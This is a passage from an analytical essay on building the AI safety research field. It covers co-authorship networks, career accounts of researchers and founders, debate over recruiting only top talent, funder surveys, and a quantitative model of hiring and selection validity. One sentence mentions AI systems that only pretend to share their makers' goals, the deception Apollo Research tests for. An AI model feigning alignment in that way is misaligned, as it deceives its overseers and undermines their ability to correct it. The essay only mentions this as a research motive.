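These 46 people did not necessarily produce 58% of the research, because somebody who joins a paper with 50 authors gains 49 connections at once, whatever they contributed. The concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. When they rewired the connections at random but kept each author's number of connections the same, the figure was 38.3%.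 Most of the concentration would therefore arise in any network where a few people have very many co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the two fields as extremely fragile because removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share of paths through the top 1% to zero. But the same happens in both randomised networks. The share of paths through the top 5%, which is more informative, fell from 88.1% to 81.8% in the real network and from 77.0% to 44.2% in the rewired one, so the real network was less fragile by this measure. Removing the same 100 people raised the share of collaborations within one field only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

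### People who started something new

Paper counts miss much of the value of people who open new lines of research or found organisations. Several such people describe their careers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an early 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Capacity-building here means bringing people into the field and training them.

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In his first week at university in 2015, somebody gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 a grant allowed him to start research alongside his doctorate. He then paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their makers' goals, and that nobody was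 building tests for this.

Hobbhahn says Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop a research plan and found his first colleagues. He also credits the personal grant, encouragement from people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all of these, crediting MATS, the grant and the donors each with its whole value would be the same double counting as with a manager and a team.

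Hobbhahn's account is good evidence about what helped him, but it cannot show how soon somebody else would have filled the gap he noticed in early 2023. If there was a 30% chance each year that somebody else would found an equally good organisation, the field would have waited a little over three years on average. Hobbhahn's marginal impact would then be about three years of Apollo's work, minus whatever he would have achieved elsewhere. If the chance was 5%, the average wait would have been 20 years.

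Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped pioneer interpretability, the study of AI models' inner workings. Part of his influence came through people he trained, such as Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Nanda nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships. He then joined Anthropic, where Olah mentored him and he found that interpretability suited him. By his account, he was almost certain to stay in AI safety after that.

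A publication count would credit Nanda for his later papers, although Olah's teaching may have improved them, just as good supervisors improved the careers of German doctoral students. But Nanda chose AI safety before he worked with Olah, and might have done equally good work under another mentor. The case also cannot show how long interpretability would have taken to develop without Olah. Estimating that would require finding out who else was working on similar ideas at the time, and whether they got them from him.

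Ryan Kidd's path shows how selection can miss people. After two research organisations turned him down, he took part in the pilot of MATS, a training programme started by full-time students at Stanford. He sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, was invited to join the team, and has helped to lead MATS since late 2022. The two organisations may have judged his research correctly, since they were not looking for someone to run a training programme. A single case also does not show how often rejected applicants go on to succeed.

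All these stories come from people who did well. The grantmaker asked people whose work seemed valuable, and acknowledges cherry-picking them to some extent. Someone who attended the same programmes and then founded an organisation that failed would not appear. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field, but those organisations may not have done as well as Apollo.

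### The argument for recruiting only the best

Most of these people needed some encouragement to enter the field. In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Richard Ngo (2025) argues that the people who matter most rarely need it. He had donated about $460,000 that year, including money for a public debate about AI, which he wrote in November that he would no longer fund.

Ngo answered that he used to think the people who worried about AI early had mostly been lucky to be right. He now thinks they were skilled, and that impact is heavy-tailed because some people are much better than others. He believes the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately those who joined very early, and that people who need a softer message, or need to see others join first, can rarely think clearly about the problem. He therefore wants to aim outreach at the very best people instead of recruiting many and hoping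 something good comes of it. He admits that he needed a lot of social proof before he joined, and says he was lucky to meet exceptional people who changed how he thought.

Repeated success is good evidence of skill, as the physicists' citation records showed. But recognising early that AI would advance quickly is closer to a single success. If 1,000 small groups each adopt an unpopular belief with a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be right without any special insight. Several later correct predictions by early entrants on unrelated questions would be better evidence for Ngo's view.

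Early entrants could also stand out for reasons other than ability. They have had more years to develop their ideas, they started when easy discoveries were still available, and they shaped the field's idea of good thinking. Ngo himself has similarly suggested that the founders of a way of thinking may look brilliant to the people who adopt it because the founders know best how to use it.

Wide recruitment could still succeed even if Ngo is right about early entrants. Suppose 10% of a field's 100 early entrants are outstanding, compared with 2% of the 1,000 people who joined later. Early entrants are then overrepresented among the outstanding researchers, but 20 of the 30 joined later. Whether finding those 20 was worthwhile depends on the resources spent recruiting the other 980 and on what those 980 contributed.

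### The replies to Ngo

In one reply, someone who worked in the field suspected that early entry depended more on luck and social contagion than on ability. About a dozen people who had attended the same university college between 2017 and 2020 were now working full-time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. If people had joined purely because they reasoned well about AI, they should have been spread more evenly across the colleges. The dozen may still be very able, since even an excellent researcher might first hear of the field from a friend. But the other colleges probably had equally able students who never heard of it and could be found through outreach.

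Another person agreed that a few people make most of the progress on hard problems and that nobody should water down the message, but still favoured spreading the main arguments widely. Identifying the best people takes a lot of resources and is unreliable, while reaching many people can take few. Capable people who lack confidence might also give up after hearing a bad version of the arguments. This person had hosted about 60 people at eight retreats and, of those they got to know well, judged that only two understood the core ideas. This supports Ngo's view that few people meet a high standard, at least by one host's judgement, but the host had to meet dozens of people to find those two.

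Aiming for the very best researchers is difficult because errors in judging ability can exclude many of them. If a recruiter's ratings correlate at 0.5 with ability and both follow a bell curve, approaching only the top-rated 5% reaches about 36% of the people who are truly in the top 1%. Ngo has himself written that funders find it hard to tell who will do good research, and to recognise good research even in hindsight.

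Ngo could answer that a demanding message filters people without anybody having to assess them, because those who find it off-putting leave. That works if the people who leave are less able, but not if they are capable people who are unsure of themselves or already have a good job.

Others questioned whether a few excellent thinkers matter more than a larger number of good ones. One participant argued that many people could do safety research whose results are easy to check, and that this work could make AI systems safe enough to help with the harder, more conceptual research that only a few people can do today. The participant also thought much of the early work looked overconfident and was probably wrong. People who disagree about the quality of that work would also disagree about who the best researchers are, as in the argument over MATS's participants.

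One person who sided with Ngo said that none of the later entrants they most respected had needed persuading to join. That list, however, could not include anyone who would have been just as good but never joined because nobody persuaded them.

The two sides were also partly discussing different goals. Ngo was writing about outreach to potential researchers, while several replies were about voters and politicians. A campaign for new laws may need millions of supporters, and most of them don't need to be good at research.

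### Coefficient Giving's surveys

The grantmaker's essay cites two surveys in support of broad programmes, which Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. Each asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents included a programme or organisation funded by the grantmaker's team in their top four influences. They wrote their answers without seeing a list of options.

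| Influence | Respondents who named it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |

The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting, so its low figure is weak evidence of its influence today. The result for Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the field's early days, gives Ngo's view some support, because it suggests that one person's writing can bring in many people without a recruitment programme. The essay also describes written and video content as fairly heavy-tailed, since most of it reaches few people, whereas a programme or event can be useful without being outstanding.

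The 60% is probably too high as an estimate for the whole field. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. If a third of the respondents came from such organisations and all of them named a funded programme, only 40% of the others would have needed to name one to reach 60% overall. Respondents may also have thought of these programmes more readily because the programmes' funder was asking the questions. The grantmaker mentions both problems and says the team tries to correct for them when it uses the results.

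A major influence can also make little difference to whether somebody joins the field. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guessed that meeting people at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell thought he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Both could truthfully list these among their top influences, but the field gained some months of work as a result, rather than two whole careers.

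That difference matters for the essay's main argument, that recruiting can multiply a person's impact. Suppose a researcher spends a year recruiting and brings in one person who is half as productive and stays for ten years. The field loses one year of the researcher's work and gains the equivalent of five. But if the recruit would have joined a year later anyway, the gain is only half a year, and the researcher would have contributed more by continuing to do research.

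The grantmaker believes that many of the people whom large safety organisations are about to hire could found capacity-building organisations, or join them early, and would have more impact there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know how many of them could do this, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. He found it very unclear whether Redwood, by doing research directly, or MATS, by training others, had produced more good work. The grantmaker has an interest in the conclusion, because its team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, largely to programmes like these, and was looking for more people to fund.

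One commenter on the essay argued that AI progress weakens the case for training beginners, and guessed that about half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The grantmaker replied that people often begin useful work within a year of getting involved. Other commenters thought most of the value comes from work outside research, such as explaining the risks to the public and policymakers.

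The surveys cannot settle the dispute with Ngo because they count every respondent equally. If 60% of researchers came through funded programmes but the most valuable tenth entered the field on their own, both sides could be right about the facts. Coefficient Giving could test this by asking independent reviewers to rate respondents' work without knowing how each respondent entered the field. It could then compare what influenced the highest-rated respondents with what influenced the rest.

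## Choosing whom to hire: a worked model

An organisation has one research post and 100 applicants. It rates them all and offers the job to the highest-rated applicant. Its gain depends on how widely the applicants' later output varies and on selection validity, the correlation between ratings at hiring and later performance.

The model assumes that output is lognormal and that the ratings follow a bell curve. Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, and r is the correlation between that logarithm and the ratings. Nobody has measured sigma for applicants to AI safety jobs, so the model uses physicists' citations as a proxy. Sinatra and colleagues' model implies a sigma of about 0.87 for citations over a career and 0.46 for Q, the lasting personal factor. The career figure includes differences in luck and in how many papers people write, which the figure for Q excludes.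 The figure for Q probably understates how much applicants differ, because the physicists all had long careers.

### From ratings to expected output

An applicant whose rating is z standard deviations above the mean can be expected to produce

e^(rσz − r²σ²/2)

times as much as the average applicant. With r = 0.5 and sigma = 0.87, the calculation has four steps:

1. The highest of 100 ratings is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the second highest is 2.15 above it.
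2. Because the correlation is only 0.5, the employer should expect the logarithm of output to be half as far above its mean, at 1.25 and 1.07 standard deviations.
3. Multiplying by sigma gives 1.09 and 0.93.
4. Subtracting r²σ²/2, which is 0.095, and taking the exponential gives 2.7 and 2.3 times the average applicant's output.

The subtraction in step 4 is needed because a few very productive people raise the average above the median. The exact averages over many such pools are slightly higher, at 2.76 for the top-rated applicant and 2.34 for the runner-up, because pools with an unusually high top rating raise the average more than pools with a low one lower it. The top-rated applicant is therefore expected to produce 18% more.

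The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. In the Pareto rows, the ratings rank applicants as accurately as in the corresponding lognormal rows.

| Distribution of output | Ratings | Top-rated, as a multiple of the average | Runner-up, as a multiple of the average | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, sigma = 0.46 | r = 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 9% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 0.87 | r = 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 18% |
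| Pareto, alpha = 2 | r = 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 30% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 0.46 | Perfect | 2.9 | 2.4 | 19% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 0.87 | Perfect | 6.5 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | Perfect | 8.9 | 4.4 | 100% |

The leads in the table are based on average outputs, so a few pools with an extraordinary best applicant raise them. In a typical pool, perfect ratings would give a lead of about 25% under the lognormal distribution with sigma = 0.87, and 41% under the Pareto distribution.

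Careful selection is worthwhile, since even with r = 0.5 the chosen applicant is expected to produce almost three times as much as someone picked at random. But the employer can have little confidence in its choice between the top two, because at the same r the top-rated applicant will be more productive than the runner-up only about 56% of the time.

The choice of curve matters a great deal if the employer can identify the best applicant without error. The best applicant is then expected to produce twice as much as the runner-up under the Pareto distribution, whatever the size of the pool, but only 1.4 times as much under the lognormal. With r = 0.5, the two curves give almost the same expected output for the top-rated applicant, because that person is usually not the most productive, so an organisation with ordinary hiring methods has little reason to worry about which curve is right.

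### More applicants or better ratings

If r is 0.5 and sigma is 0.87, increasing the pool from 100 to 200 applicants raises the expected output of the person hired by 11%. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 has the same effect. Increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 raises expected output by 37%, about as much as keeping 100 applicants and raising r to 0.67.

Better ratings are even more valuable when the existing ones are poor. At r = 0.2, doubling the pool adds 4%, while raising r to 0.3 adds 22%. With perfect ratings, doubling the pool adds 22% under the lognormal distribution and 41% under the Pareto. 80,000 Hours advises employers to invest heavily in both advertising and selection when performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable. The model suggests starting with selection, unless advertising is very cheap or reaches much better people.

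Robert Wiblin used spreadsheet simulations to study the same problem in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). He wanted to know why organisations with many applicants still say that losing their first choice would be a serious setback. When he drew applicants from a bell curve, the gap between the best two shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When he drew them from a lognormal distribution, the gap grew. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to contain somebody extraordinary, and the second effect was stronger in the lognormal simulation. He concluded that the top candidate for a highly competitive job may not be replaceable.

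Assuming perfect ratings, Wiblin found that the gap stays the same as the number of applicants grows if sigma is 0.4. With imperfect ratings, the gap depends on the spread of the employer's forecasts, which is r times sigma. For r = 0.5, that spread is 0.44 if applicants vary as much as career citations do, just above 0.4, and 0.23 if they vary only as much as Q. With a sigma of 0.87, going from 100 to 1,000 applicants would increase the expected gap by about half if ratings were perfect, but only by about a tenth if r were 0.5, and the top applicant's percentage lead would then fall from 18% to 14%. Wiblin's surprising result therefore mostly disappears when ratings are as inaccurate as they usually are.

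He suspected that measurement error would shrink the gaps, and confirmed it in another spreadsheet by multiplying each applicant's output by a random factor, typically between 0.4 and 2.2. This is a small error. If 95% of the factors fell in that range and sigma was 1, the ratings would correlate at about 0.9 with the logarithm of output. A correlation of 0.5 would require a range of about 1/30 to 30.

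One organisation that was trying to hire ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. In Wiblin's lognormal simulation, the tenth and eleventh applicants differed only a twentieth as much as the first and second. With r = 0.5 and a sigma of 0.87, they differ about a tenth as much, or by 4% of the average applicant's output. An organisation that hires ten people from such a pool should not spend long deciding who gets the last place.

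Real applicants may differ less from one another than these simulations assume. Wiblin pointed out that people who would be bad at a job rarely apply, and the most talented may be looking for something more senior. Daniel and Todd suggest that heavily selected groups may instead be more unequal than the general population, which would make the top candidates for competitive jobs harder to replace. Extra applicants might also be worse than the first 100, because the most suitable people apply without encouragement, or better, because the strongest candidates are busy in other jobs until somebody approaches them.

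### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists have measured selection validity for many hiring methods and recently revised their estimates downwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier reviews had overcorrected the raw correlations.

The correction deals with a real problem, range restriction. A study can measure job performance only for people who have the job. If their employer hired only people with high test scores, employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, and they correlate less strongly with performance than applicants' scores would. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.30. If the standard deviation of their scores is 67% of the applicants', the standard formula for selection on the test itself raises the estimate to 0.42. If it is 86%, the formula raises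 the estimate only to 0.34.

About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, few of whom had been hired on the basis of the test being studied. Their scores should therefore vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier reviews had nevertheless applied large corrections taken from studies in which employers did use the test to hire.

The table compares Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates with the revised ones listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last two columns apply the revised figures to the pool of 100 applicants with a sigma of 0.87.

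| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Top-rated, as a multiple of the average | Lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 15% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 14% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 11% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.9 | 11% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 2% |

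In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. By these estimates, replacing casual conversations with structured interviews raises the expected output of an employer's hire by more than half, at little cost.

Combining methods works better than using one. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of up to five common methods and found an average of 0.47. The model's value of 0.5 therefore describes an employer that selects slightly better than this average.

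The revision is still in dispute, especially for ability tests. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) object that Sackett and colleagues assumed, without checking, that scores vary almost as much among employees as among applicants. Employees also become more alike when weak performers lose their jobs and strong ones get promoted. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer an older analysis of American government data, which estimates the validity of ability tests at 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs. The uncorrected figure for those jobs is 0.32, so more than half of the 0.74 comes from corrections for the narrower spread of scores among employees and for unreliable measures of performance.

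In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that the older analysis relied on an implausible estimate that the standard deviation of applicants' scores was about 50% higher than that of employees in a typical job. When they repeated the method on a newer set of about 38,000 people, the difference was only 6%. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, have since called the revised ranking "flawed and misleading", partly because differences in range restriction alone may make some selection methods seem more valid than others.

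This dispute matters more for deciding whether to use ability tests than for choosing between the top two candidates. If the validity is 0.74, the top-rated applicant is expected to produce 4.3 times as much as the average one, instead of 1.9 times. But even then the lead over the runner-up is only 29%. AI safety organisations' gains from a general test would be smaller than these figures if most of their applicants have already passed through selective universities and fellowships, because the applicants' scores would vary less.

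All these estimates are for supervisors' ratings of overall performance, not research output. A supervisor may value reliability and cooperation, while a researcher's output also depends on whether a project happens to work. For AI safety research, r could therefore be well below 0.5. The estimates also vary widely between workplaces. The validity of structured interviews is 0.18 or lower in about one setting in ten. Sackett and colleagues advise employers to treat the averages as a guide to which methods are likely to help, not as forecasts for a particular job.

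### What this implies for work trials

A work trial is a long work sample, in which a candidate does the actual job for days or weeks. The revised validity of 0.33 for work samples may not apply to trials that last several weeks, because none of the estimates is for trials that long. In the programming course described earlier, performance on a single program correlated at 0.79 with lasting productivity on similar programs, so a trial can be informative if it closely resembles the job.

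A trial is also useful only as far as it adds to what the employer already knows. If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, a work sample has a validity of 0.33, and their scores correlate at 0.3, the best combination of the two has a validity of 0.47.

Suppose the organisation first rates all 100 applicants with a validity of 0.5 and then gives the top five a one-month trial. If the trial adds only as much as an average work sample, the expected output of the person hired rises by about 5%. If the trial accounts for a quarter of the variation the first ratings left unexplained, the gain is about 25%, more than twice the gain from doubling the number of applicants.

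Over a three-year job, a gain of 5% is worth about five months of an average applicant's output, and a gain of 25% about two years. Five one-month trials require five months' pay and a good deal of supervision, although candidates may do some useful work during them. Trials are therefore barely worth running if they are weak, but well worth running if they are informative. An organisation could find out which kind it has by comparing candidates' trial scores with reviewers' ratings of their research two years later.

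80,000 Hours gives candidates trials before hiring them. These take days of both sides' time, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this limits how many people it can consider. Long trials can also put off strong candidates who would have to leave another job to take part. An employer could offer part-time trials, or ask to see work these candidates have already done.

### The runner-up or nobody

Some organisations leave the post empty if their first choice declines the offer. In the model, this means turning down someone expected to produce 2.34 times as much as the average applicant, only because the first choice was expected to produce 2.76 times as much.

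The organisation could instead reopen the search. If it hires the top-rated of 100 new applicants six months later, it loses half a year of the runner-up's work, worth 1.17 times an average applicant's yearly output. It then gains 0.42 times that yearly output each year, so it would need almost three years to recover the loss, without counting the cost of the second search.

A policy of "the best or nobody" makes sense within a narrow range of costs. Suppose the organisation could get c times an average applicant's output by using one researcher's pay and supervision elsewhere. If c is below 2.34, it should hire the runner-up when the first choice declines. If c is above 2.76, it should hire neither. Between those values, it should hire the first choice but not the runner-up.

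Managers report much larger gaps than the model predicts. Average answers in the Rethink Priorities survey implied that the first choice leads the second by nearly 50%. With r = 0.5, the model gives a lead that large only if sigma is about 1.9, which would mean the top 1% of applicants produce 34% of all output. Some managers may have subtracted pay and management time before comparing the candidates. Others may recruit from small pools for unusual jobs, or may overestimate how well their hiring process separates the top two.

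The lognormal model also assumes that no hire has a negative effect, so it leaves out a common reason for caution. A bad hire can take up colleagues' time, damage the organisation's relations with AI companies, or publish work that speeds up dangerous development. In the model, the top-rated applicant has an 18% chance of producing less than the average applicant, and the runner-up has a 23% chance.

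Suppose that everyone who falls below that average does harm instead of producing a little. Ignoring pay, hiring the runner-up is still better than leaving the post empty unless the harm from each failure exceeds nine times what an average applicant produces in a year. For an applicant picked at random, the threshold is only one times that output. The danger of a bad hire is therefore a strong reason to choose carefully, but a weak reason to reject the second-best of 100 applicants. It matters most in jobs where one mistake could do enormous damage or where the organisation cannot easily dismiss people.

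Where supervisors' time limits hiring, the top-rated applicant's 18% lead disappears if that person needs 18% more supervision than the runner-up.

### What the field gains or loses

An organisation's best choice is not always the best one for AI safety as a whole, because what the rejected candidate does next also matters. Suppose the top-rated applicant has several other offers and an 80% chance of staying in the field if rejected, while the runner-up has a 50% chance. Suppose also that each would be as productive elsewhere in the field as at this organisation, and would not take a job from somebody else.

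| Decision | Output of the person hired | Expected output of the person rejected | Total for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the top-rated applicant | 2.76 | 50% of 2.34 = 1.17 | 3.9 |
| Hire the runner-up | 2.34 | 80% of 2.76 = 2.21 | 4.5 |

Hiring the runner-up adds more to the field but less to the organisation. Under these assumptions, the field gains the hired person's output multiplied by the chance that they would otherwise have left the field. That is 0.55 for the top-rated applicant (20% of 2.76) and 1.17 for the runner-up (50% of 2.34). The top-rated applicant's output is only 18% higher, so hiring them is better for the field only if their chance of leaving is at least 85% of the runner-up's.

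Organisations cannot measure these chances accurately, and one that always hired its second choice would soon have weaker staff than its rivals. But a funder can help by making sure that strong rejected candidates learn of other openings, or by offering some of them grants. 80,000 Hours tells job seekers that even a fully replaceable person can do good by taking a job, because the person who would otherwise have taken it is free to do something else. That helps the field only if the other person finds useful work.

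Hiring a star from another safety group is partly a transfer. Suppose Group A hires a researcher who produces 2.76 at Group B, and Group B fills the vacancy with somebody who produces 2.34. Group A could instead have hired somebody who produces 2.34 and left the star at Group B, so the field gets 5.1 from the two researchers either way. By hiring the star, Group A gains 0.42 and Group B loses the same amount.

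If Group B takes six months to find a replacement, the field loses 1.17. Group B's remaining staff may also lose a valuable colleague or supervisor. The move can still be worthwhile if the star fits better at Group A. If they become 20% more productive there, the field gains 0.55 a year and makes up for the vacancy in a little over two years. A donor who pays for such a hire should therefore ask what the researcher will be able to do at the new organisation that they couldn't do at the old one.

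### One top researcher or three good ones

In the model, an organisation can hire either its top-rated applicant or the next three on its list, who each cost a third as much.

The next three applicants are a better choice than the top-rated one if their outputs can simply be added together. With r = 0.5 and a sigma of 0.87, the three are expected to produce 2.34, 2.14 and 2.00 times the average applicant's output. That is 6.5 in total, compared with 2.76 for the top-rated applicant. Even with perfect ratings, the three would together produce 1.8 times as much as the best applicant, or 19% more if output followed a Pareto distribution with alpha = 2. The best applicant would match all three only if alpha fell to about 1.8, where the top 1% produce 13% of total output.

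The comparison changes if the three hires' work overlaps. In the extreme case, all three attempt the same problem and only the best result counts. With perfect ratings, the best of the three is the runner-up, so the organisation should hire the top-rated applicant, who produces 42% more. But with r = 0.5, the best of the three is expected to produce 3.6 times the average applicant's output, about 30% more than the top-rated applicant, because hiring three people gives the organisation three chances to find someone much better than their rating. Hiring the top-rated applicant becomes the better choice only when r exceeds roughly 0.8, which is higher than any estimate of selection validity above.

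An organisation that has watched a researcher work for years may have a much more accurate estimate of their ability than a rating with r = 0.5 provides. Choosing one proven star over three newcomers could then be right.

Overlap also favours the star if there are some ideas the other three cannot find. In the earlier example, very good researchers could find only 80 of an area's 100 ideas. In an untouched area, three of them find 53 ideas in their first year, while the star finds 30. After very good researchers have done ten years of work in the area, three more of them find only 1.5 ideas in a year, while the star finds 6.7. The star matches the three after about four and a half years of such work. An organisation should therefore prefer several good researchers in a new area, and a star in an area where good researchers have stopped making progress.

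This comparison's main omission is supervision. If the star needs none, the three lose their advantage in the additive case once supervising each of them reduces the supervisor's output by more than 1.2 times what an average applicant produces. Junior researchers who need daily help from a very productive supervisor could easily exceed that figure, while three experienced people who choose their own projects probably would not.
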